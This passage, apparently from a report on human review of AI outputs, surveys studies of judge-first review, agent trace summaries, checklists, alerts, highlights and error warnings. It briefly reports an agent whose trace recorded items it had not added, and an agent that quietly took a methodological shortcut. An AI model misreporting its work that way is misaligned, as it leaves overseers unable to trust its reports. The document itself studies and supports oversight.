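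Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. The AI-first group caught 65% of the errors and the judge-first group caught 52%, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

This gap amounts to little more than one recording per participant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but there is no firm evidence that judging first lowered accuracy in the last block. A large benefit in that block looks unlikely.

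Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

### Whether the doctors doubted themselves first

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers think the 96% figure may have made the system seem more authoritative than it was.

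*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* provides some support for this. In the study, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Over the whole experiment, average confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37. Trust ratings varied more between participants, and there were only two per block, compared with ten for confidence. A decline in trust would therefore take longer to become statistically significant even if both declines had started together. Schlicker and colleagues call their explanation tentative.

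Deferring to the AI would have been reasonable for someone who believed the 96% figure. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 86% of the time. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, it is right in only 20% of disagreements. The doctor can't tell from a single disagreement whether the AI is faulty, but the number of disagreements is a good clue, because there should be about two in every ten recordings with the working system and five in ten with the faulty one.

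Most participants apparently did not notice such a change, but judge-first review stores the initial answers, so software could automatically count how often they disagree with the AI. A hospital could then investigate a sudden increase even if no doctor had reported a problem. Judging first has this advantage even if it does not improve the final answers.

### Limits of the experiment

All participants went through the blocks in the same order, and no group used an AI system that stayed reliable. Fatigue may therefore have contributed to the loss of confidence, although it did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the initial answers. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so their effects cannot be separated.

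An AI system that is always wrong is also an unusual test, because in practice a fault might affect only some patients or come and go. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well people catch rare errors in a good system, because the AI made only one error in the first block. The participants worked in a quiet setting without access to the patient or other clinical information, and that access could have helped them reject a wrong answer.

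The type of error may partly explain why the results differ from those of Buçinca and colleagues. People who disagreed with the AI about a meal could look at the photograph again and see the ingredient it had overlooked, but someone unsure about a faint heart murmur could replay the recording and still be unsure. Judging first may therefore work better when the reviewer can settle a disagreement by checking something, such as a medication list or a marked exercise, though neither experiment tested this.

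### Where judging first is practical

The method suits tasks with a short answer that the reviewer can work out without the AI, such as grading an exercise or assigning a document to a category. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to cases that took more than ten minutes. This increase was not statistically significant across all participants, but among those who followed the instructions it was about a minute and a half and was significant.

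Reviewers may still abandon a correct answer when the AI's answer differs from theirs, as participants did in the heart-sound and guilt experiments. The software should therefore do more than offer buttons to keep or change the answer. It could ask the reviewer to point to the evidence that settles the disagreement, or send the case to a second reader who has seen neither answer. These safeguards are untested.

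Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Routing could select those cases. If recording a judgement took one minute, reviewers would spend almost 17 hours a day recording judgements for all 1,000 drafts in the earlier example, but just over three hours for the 200 that the filter selected.

### Long drafts and the work of agents

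Asking reviewers for their own complete answer first is rarely practical when the output is a long report or a computer program, because they would have to write one themselves. A coding agent may also run dozens of commands in a session, and it would save little work for a user who had to decide on each one beforehand.

One alternative is to make reviewers answer questions about the AI's work before they approve it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. After a first look, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both, and the rest clicked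 a button to continue.

Those who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who answered the "what if" question but not significantly fewer than those who only clicked the button. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the assumptions question was associated with lower odds of judging a draft correctly than no question. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add such questions to a review screen. These participants had also read the draft before the questions appeared, so the draft may have shaped their answers.

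Reviewers can come closer to judge-first review by writing down what the output should contain before they read it. A physician could read the parent's message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, note "needs urgent care today" and then open the AI's reply. The reply, which lacks that warning, would conflict with the note. Before reading the letter with the wrong dose, the physician would copy "5 mg" from the medication list. A programmer could write down the balance they expect after a refund before running the billing code. Before an agent cleans up old branches, the user could list the branches it may delete and then compare its commands with the list.

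This should help most with omissions, but none of these experiments tested that. The note is limited by the reviewer's knowledge. A physician with outdated views on vaccination would write down the same outdated advice as the draft. A list of expected contents could also narrow the reviewer's attention, as looking for nodules did for the radiologists who missed the gorilla, so the reviewer would still need to read the draft for errors the list doesn't cover.

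## Presenting AI work so that errors can be found

A physician who writes down "5 mg" before opening the drafted letter still has to find the dose in it and compare the two. A screen can make this easier by displaying the task's requirements together with the AI system's output, the evidence for that output, and any assumptions the system made.

Assumptions are easy to overlook because the finished output seldom mentions them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an AI agent had to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. The answer is a single dollar amount, but it depends on choices that the agent often made without asking.

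| Part of the question | What happened | What a reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket for the five-year-old | The agent often failed to find the youth price and estimated it | That the price is an estimate, and where the agent looked |
| Day of the visit | Prices differed from day to day | Which day's price the agent used |
| Where the family lives | The agent assumed they were not Washington State residents | The assumption, next to the total |

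### What people miss in a full record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent produces a trace, which records its plan, its actions and the reasons for them, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

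In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the full trace. They could also change the plan or take over the browser, so the results reflect both the person and the agent. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth price. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right total.

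Participants found the trace long and repetitive. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes another system, where five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading. A trace can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three added items when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed it.

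### Three kinds of summary

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots
- a list of requirements, ticked if the agent had met them, followed by the agent's assumptions.

Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as the right response for some tasks. They could consult the full trace at any time. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

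| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Written justification | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The best and worst displays differ by six answers, and each display had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the requirements list may have been easier to find. People also spent the most time on wrong answers when they used that list, which may have helped them. But time can't explain the whole pattern, because people spent less time with the written justification than with the flowchart and still did better.

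### Why a sensible process is convincing

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows the plan clearly and leaves out most of the detail. In the appetiser task, the plan was sound, but in most failed attempts the agent never scrolled down to the recipe section.

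A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because most runs that end in a wrong answer have one too. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs that end in a right answer and 80% of runs that end in a wrong one. Seeing a reasonable process should then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of error only from 10% to 8.6%. If the answer is an aquarium's youth ticket price, checking it on the aquarium's website would give the reviewer much stronger evidence.

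Leaving out the process does not solve the problem either. Participants struggled to understand the requirements list without the process, and they opened the full trace eight times with the list, compared with four times with the flowchart.

Sometimes the method is itself a requirement. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. By luck, its figures fell within the accepted range, so a reviewer who checked only the result would have approved it. A requirements list could have exposed the shortcut if it had included "one average for each fly" and shown those averages as evidence.

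### Faster checks and more confidence

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that also showed requirements and assumptions. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted, and icons linked to the supporting text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

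The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
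| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner on average with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. If the times are normally distributed, the effect size (g = −0.65) means that about 74% of catches with the new interface were faster than the average catch with the ordinary trace. The confidence interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Across all answers, the average difference was only about 12 seconds.

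The effect on accuracy was below the threshold for a "small" effect and amounted to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from accepting two more right answers.

The rise in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants' average confidence was 5.05 when they approved a right answer and 3.64 when they approved a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so a team could no longer have used low confidence to decide which approvals to send to a second reviewer. The averages for wrong answers come from only 11 missed errors per display, so they need confirming.

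Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers set the ticks by hand to match the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A safer design might leave each requirement unticked until the reviewer has opened the evidence, but the researchers did not test this. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

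### Interactive formats for checking reasoning

Web research is hard to summarise because the evidence is spread over many pages, whereas a solution to a mathematics problem can fit on one screen. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of presenting such solutions to 125 US undergraduates. Each student used one format to check ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, and the student had to identify the faulty step.

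The plain format was ordinary text. The interactive formats showed the problem and a summary of its key facts on the left and the solution on the right, with matching colours for each quantity. One presented the solution as text in separate steps, one as simplified computer code, and one as a graph in which lines connected each quantity to those calculated from it.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
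|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants gave significantly more accurate verdicts with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. No two formats differed significantly in the time participants took. Avoiding a solid block of text therefore seems reasonable, but the results do not show that the graph is the best replacement.

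The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure here, because a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Identifying the faulty step is a better test, and the interactive formats did well on it. The experiment gives little information about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution. The interactive formats also changed several things at once, so the gain might come from the summary of key facts, the layout or the colours.

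The graph succeeded where the flowchart in the Microsoft study did poorly, probably because the graph contained the numbers and operations, so a student could redo each calculation on the spot. The flowchart mainly showed actions such as looking up a review, and a participant had to open a screenshot to check whether the agent had done them properly. A diagram is probably most useful when it contains what the reviewer needs to check the result, and not only the order of the steps.

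### The effort needed to flag an error

The effort it takes to report a suspected error affects how many errors reviewers report. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in an experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026). They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect.

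Participants who had to type a value flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Beck and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint that accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and that the difference disappeared after they adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. Typing seems to have changed the decision criterion, so that people wanted more evidence before they flagged a figure. Having to find the right value may also have shown some of them that the AI's figure was correct.

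A short calculation shows why extra effort would have this effect. Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that an output is wrong. Approving a wrong output costs the reviewer L minutes of later trouble, flagging a correct one costs F minutes, and flagging takes e minutes longer than approving. Flagging is worthwhile for the reviewer if pL is greater than e + (1 − p)F, which means that p must be greater than

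p* = (e + F)/(L + F)

If L is 10, F is 1 and flagging takes no extra time, the reviewer should flag anything with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. If flagging takes two extra minutes, the threshold rises to 27%. A physician who thought there was a 20% chance that a dose was wrong would flag it in the first case and approve it in the second.

Flagging an error should therefore take no more effort than approving the output. This matters most when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a wrong dose. In the emissions experiment, missed errors and false alarms counted equally towards accuracy, so a drop in one could offset a rise in the other.

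A physician could click a paragraph to mark it as doubtful without rewriting it. Beck and colleagues propose that one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct those the first group flags. An organisation could also make approval slightly harder, for example by asking the reviewer to click the entry in the medication list that supports the dose. The experiment included neither arrangement. A "cannot confirm" button would help reviewers who have doubts but no proof. Some participants in the first Microsoft study similarly wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked them to accept or reject an action.

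### Bonuses and sceptical reviewers

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but catching some errors also required knowledge that a bonus could not provide. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for classifying emissions.

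Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants completed the attitude survey, which the researchers ran a week before the task.

This finding is a correlation, so it does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work. The Greek teachers disliked the idea of AI grading but still left harsh AI grades too low. An organisation could reasonably avoid choosing only AI enthusiasts as reviewers, but it would learn more by testing candidates on outputs with known errors than by asking their opinions of AI.

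### Checklists

A list of requirements on the screen works as a checklist, and checklists have helped people find errors in automatically generated work. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight hospital physicists reviewed radiotherapy plans from an automated planning tool. Half of the plans contained a deliberate error. Without a checklist, the physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%). Two weeks later, using a checklist on a similar set of plans, they found 35 of 40 (88%).

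Some of this gain may come from practice, since everyone used the checklist second. In a follow-up, the researchers randomly assigned trainees to work with or without one. Trainees with the checklist found 21 of 30 errors (70%), and those without it found 21 of 40 (53%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and some people in the checklist group dropped out, which could have left the more diligent ones. The evidence favours the checklist but is not conclusive.

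The first checklist had 90 items, and most of the physicists thought it was too long. Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18, removing items that duplicated the normal review and keeping those that addressed likely failures of the automated tool. An organisation could build a similar list from errors its own AI system has made.

A checklist shows people where to look, but they still have to recognise the error. When a plan failed to cover the intended target area, half of the physicists noticed without the checklist and all of them did with it. Among the trainees, none noticed without it and only 17% did with it.

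Studies of checklists in medical imaging have had mixed results. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 20 students a checklist for reading chest X-rays and compared them with 20 who had none. On images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for those without it. The groups did not differ significantly on images with one abnormality, but the test included only three of these. The paper also cites an experiment by Berbaum and colleagues in which a checklist disrupted experienced radiologists' normal way of working. Experts may gain more from a short list of unfamiliar AI failures than from a reminder of what they already check.

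### Making omissions visible

A list of required items can be especially useful for catching omissions, because a missing warning shows up as an empty row. AI checkers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

*Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* describes a pilot study of a form with required items for reports on brain tumours. Of the 17 tumour-related items, 12 were each missing from 7% to 46% of free-text reports. The form made such gaps obvious, but the expert who filled it in still missed three abnormalities that it had fields for, including an aneurysm, so a completed field does not show that someone looked carefully.

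For the reply about the child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, the list could include "how soon the child needs to be seen", with space for the draft sentence that answers it. The list should come from clinical guidance or the parent's message. If an AI system derived the list from its own draft, any point missing from the draft could also be missing from the list, and every row would appear complete.

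### Splitting a review into separate passes

A reviewer could also read a draft several times, looking for something different each time. For a patient letter, the reviewer could compare every dose with the medication list in one pass, check for missing advice in another, and read the letter normally in a third.

In a related radiology technique, systematic viewing, readers inspect parts of the body in a fixed order. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, explain that this should help readers cover the whole image and so overlook less. But *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes a study in which students trained in the technique looked at more of each chest X-ray without interpreting the images any better. Complete coverage prevents search errors, but not recognition or decision errors.

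Studies of code review also provide some evidence, though not about AI-written code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites an experiment in which reviewers read either the program or its tests first. Those who started with the tests found more defects in the tests and the same share of defects in the program. The paper also cites evidence that reviewers do worse on large, complex changes, which is a reason to present AI-written code in small pieces.

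Under the search formula, splitting a review into separate passes should help only if a narrower task makes errors faster to find. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, two three-minute passes that look for the same things find 70% of errors, the same as one six-minute review. Suppose that looking only for doses cuts the average time to find a wrong dose from five minutes to two. A three-minute pass for doses would then find 78% of wrong doses, but the remaining three minutes would find only 45% of the other errors, compared with 70% in a single six-minute review.

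A separate pass is most worthwhile for errors that are both harmful and quick to check for, such as wrong doses, names and dates. If time allows, reviewers should do this in addition to the general read-through, because a narrow search can make them miss other errors.

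## Highlights, alerts and warnings

Reviewers can check for wrong doses in a separate pass, or software can mark a dose such as "50 mg" in red in a letter. The mark may stop a physician from missing the dose, but it also changes how they read the rest of the letter. Most of the evidence comes from computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas of a medical image for a radiologist to inspect.

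### How a mark changes a search

Errors don't necessarily attract attention by themselves. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) showed students abstract shapes with labels supposedly from an AI system. Wrongly labelled shapes drew no more visual attention than correctly labelled ones.

A bright mark attracts attention and is hard to ignore. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) distinguishes a mark's effect on the search from its effect on the decision. During the search, people look at the marked place early and may look less thoroughly elsewhere. A mark can also affect the decision by changing what they consider suspicious. In one experiment, participants who noticed a cancer were more likely to mistake it for a harmless lump if the software had marked a different place.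 The researchers have seen this in some of their experiments but not all.

If the letter showed "50 mg" in red, the physician would go straight to the third paragraph. They might then read the other paragraphs less carefully, or assume an odd instruction was fine because the software had not marked it.

### How many alerts are real

In the example of 1,000 drafts, 10 contain an error. Suppose an alert flags 90% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the correct ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts are real. In general,

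share of alerts that are real = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the prevalence, H is the share of faulty drafts that the software flags, and F is the share of correct drafts that it flags. The table applies the formula to 1,000 drafts.

| Prevalence | Faulty drafts flagged | Correct drafts flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
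| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.5% | 6 | 5 | 55% |

The first three rows describe the same alert. It is useful while the AI system makes many errors, but once the system improves, most of the alerts are false.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts without checking them after seeing many false ones. If a reviewer checks only half of the 59 alerts in the second row, they will see four or five of the nine real errors. The stricter alert in the last row finds only six errors, but it produces 11 alerts, so a reviewer could easily check them all. The noisier alert shows the reviewer more errors only if they check more than two-thirds of its alerts.

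Clinicians often override software, as the MASAI radiologists did for about 61% of the women in the extra-high-risk group. If only 15% of alerts are true, a perfect reviewer dismisses the other 85%, so a high override rate does not prove inattention, just as the 97% approval rate for permission prompts does not. It would be better evidence of fatigue if reviewers dismissed more true alerts as alerts accumulated, much as Anthropic's testers let more dangerous commands through after many prompts.

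### Marks on mammograms when cancer is rare

Kunar tested how well students with no medical training found cancers with the help of marks from simulated software. In each condition, the students judged 1,000 mammograms, and Kunar had added a cancer to 100 of them. In those 100 images, the software marked the cancer in 60, the wrong place in 20 and nothing in 20. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images. Only 60 of the 305 marks (20%) therefore pointed to a cancer, close to the 15% in the draft example.

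In one experiment, when marks appeared together with the image, participants missed only 6% of the correctly marked cancers. They missed far more when the mark was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no mark. False marks on healthy images also led to more false alarms.

Some of those unmarked cancers might have been hard to find anyway, and this experiment did not include a group without marks. Earlier work by Kunar and colleagues included such a group, and people missed more cancers when the marks failed than when they had no marks. In a simpler search for letters, Drew and colleagues found that wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare.

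Radiologists seem to be susceptible too. Kunar and Watson cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities outside the marked areas. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that a large comparison of mammography practices by Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in screening with computer-aided detection. That finding concerns older software and may not apply to newer systems, such as the one in MASAI, but it does show that correct marks can help in individual cases without improving overall results.

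### Marks during or after an unaided search

In another condition, Kunar's participants searched first and could then ask to see the marks, which they did on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared from the start (32% versus 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%).

In a second experiment, participants always gave a first answer before seeing the marks and a final answer afterward. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Kunar recommends this order as the default in clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration already required radiologists to read the image before using such marks.

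The improvement came mainly from images where the mark was in the wrong place. When cancers were marked correctly, showing the marks later was slightly worse, with 11% missed instead of 6%. More accurate software could therefore reduce or eliminate the advantage of showing marks later.

It is also unclear how participants found cancers when the software had marked the wrong place. They gave their second answer in about half a second on average, too quickly for a thorough new search. Their sensitivity (d′) was no higher than with immediate marks, but they were more willing to answer "present". Because they did not have to point to the cancer, anyone who mistook the wrong mark for a cancer got credit for finding the real one. Similarly, a physician who rejected a correct sentence because of a false alert could send the letter back without noticing the wrong dose.

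People may also search less carefully when they expect marks to follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected marks looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than readers who expected none. Given this evidence, it is reasonable to let reviewers read a draft before they see the alerts. Software should record what they find on that first reading, so that the organisation can tell whether they are becoming careless.

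### Highlights in a language model's reasoning

Highlights can also connect an answer to the information behind it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight key facts in a question and mark the places in their reasoning that used those facts. The researchers then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each student saw 10 answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each.

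| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Students who saw highlights were faster and accepted more right answers, but they also accepted many more wrong ones. In signal detection terms, d′, which measures how well students told right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, and the criterion rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. The highlights seem to have made students more willing to approve answers but no better at judging them.

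The harm is better established than the benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the loss on wrong answers is roughly 4 to 30 percentage points. The interval for the gain on right answers includes zero.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models are usually right, so highlights should improve people's overall accuracy in practice. The published figures support this if fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. But overall accuracy gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight. At the published rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 drafts would catch 5.5 of the 10 errors with highlights and 7.2 without them, but the highlights would also reduce the number of correct drafts wrongly rejected from 210 to 154. Missing more errors to avoid false alarms might be acceptable in a low-stakes task, but it would be a poor choice for medication doses.

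The highlights probably reassured people by showing that the answer used facts from the question, but an answer can use every fact and still combine them wrongly. Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats also used matching colours and did help students, but they changed the layout of the solution too.

### Showing how uncertain the AI is

An uncertainty display marks the parts of an output where the model has low confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, May 2026) reports an experiment with 192 people who had no medical occupation. Each answered eight difficult medical questions, with an answer to each from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to help them. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

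One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The last group saw individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when generating them.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
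|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed the share of correct decisions. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall. This may be because a model can assign a low probability to a word when several would fit, yet assign high probabilities to the words of a false claim, so most words in a wrong answer may look safe.

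None of the uncertainty displays made people check significantly more than people who saw none. Those who saw uncertainty for reasoning steps checked less. They opened links on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with no uncertainty information. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information.

Participants who were shown uncertainty information directed their checking somewhat better. They searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while the group without this information showed no significant difference. The searches they skipped therefore seem to have been mostly for right answers. This saved effort but did not help them recognise more wrong answers, perhaps because the questions were too difficult for a quick search to settle. One participant reported checking carefully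 and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

Villavicencio and colleagues also note that language models are often overconfident, which limits how useful any display of their uncertainty can be. The experiment compared a bar, a diagram and shaded text, so the designs, as well as the level of detail, may explain the differences in results. As with the confidence scores used for routing, an organisation should check the display against the model's errors before using it.

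### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Unlike an alert, a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" does not identify which drafts are suspicious. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain errors, the notice appears on all 1,000. At best, it makes reviewers more careful with every draft.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples by which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples, and its advice was wrong for all 10 samples of one type. Participants then classified more samples without the AI. The researchers wanted to know whether people would follow the wrong advice and whether they would keep making the same mistake after the AI was gone.

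Some participants in the first experiment were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | With AI: warned | With AI: not warned | Afterwards: warned | Afterwards: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
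| 1 (error rate given) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

In the second experiment, warned participants made significantly fewer of these errors overall. In the third, the same general warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People who never received advice misclassified 4% of the same samples, so even warned participants did much worse with the AI than they would have done alone.

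Vicente and Matute conclude that, in the third experiment, the warning still made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. After the AI was gone, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

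In the first experiment, participants told that 80% of the recommendations were correct had a 20% error rate with the AI, between the rates of the other two groups. The difference between the "80% correct" and "20% wrong" groups was not significant, so there is little reason to prefer either wording. Participants given no accuracy figure followed much of the AI's wrong advice, even though they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%.

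Stronger warnings have had mixed results. Kunar and Watson warned some participants that marks on mammograms could cause them to miss a cancer, but the warning had no measurable effect. In later experiments, they told one group that the marks were often incorrect and should be ignored. This reduced misses on wrongly marked images when half of the images contained a cancer, but not when 10% did, and it reduced false alarms at both rates. The comparison group was told to use the marks, so some of the difference may come from that instruction rather than the warning.

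### When an alert helps

Patterson and Kunar found that reviewers' accuracy also depends on what software displays when it finds nothing suspicious. They gave 152 students 300 mammograms each, 30 of which contained a cancer. For some students, a message appeared only beside suspicious images. Others also saw an all-clear, such as "Cancer Absent", beside every other image. Students with the all-clear messages missed more cancers and raised no fewer false alarms. The students who missed the fewest cancers saw a definite message, "Cancer Present", beside suspicious images and no message beside the others.

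Both versions flagged the same 110 images, so the experiment does not show that fewer alerts are better. The main argument for making alerts rare is based on how many alerts would be false. The experiment suggests that software should leave unflagged drafts unlabelled instead of labelling them safe.

An alert should also name the suspected error and show the evidence. If a letter were only marked "High risk" at the top, the physician would have to search the whole text. A message with "Letter: 50 mg" and "Medication list: 5 mg", linked to both places, would let the physician decide within seconds whether the dose is wrong. Dismissing the 50 false alerts would take about 8 minutes a day at 10 seconds each, but more than four hours at five minutes each, which would give reviewers a strong reason to stop checking them.

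As with routing, someone should check a random sample of the drafts that the software does not flag. In the original example, one error remains among about 941 unflagged drafts. If reviewers carefully checked 20 of these drafts a day, they would read 5,000 in 250 working days. They could expect to find about five errors if the alert still flagged 90% of faulty drafts, and about 26 if it had begun to miss half of them.

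## Planting known errors among real outputs

Highlights and alerts direct a reviewer's attention, but they don't make errors any less rare. Psychologists have tried for about twenty years to stop people from missing rare targets, and most of the obvious remedies have failed.

### Remedies that did not work

To slow people down, Wolfe and colleagues gave participants a "speeding ticket" when they answered too quickly, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Participants then took longer but were no more accurate, possibly because they decided as fast as before and then waited to answer. A review screen that disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds could have the same result.

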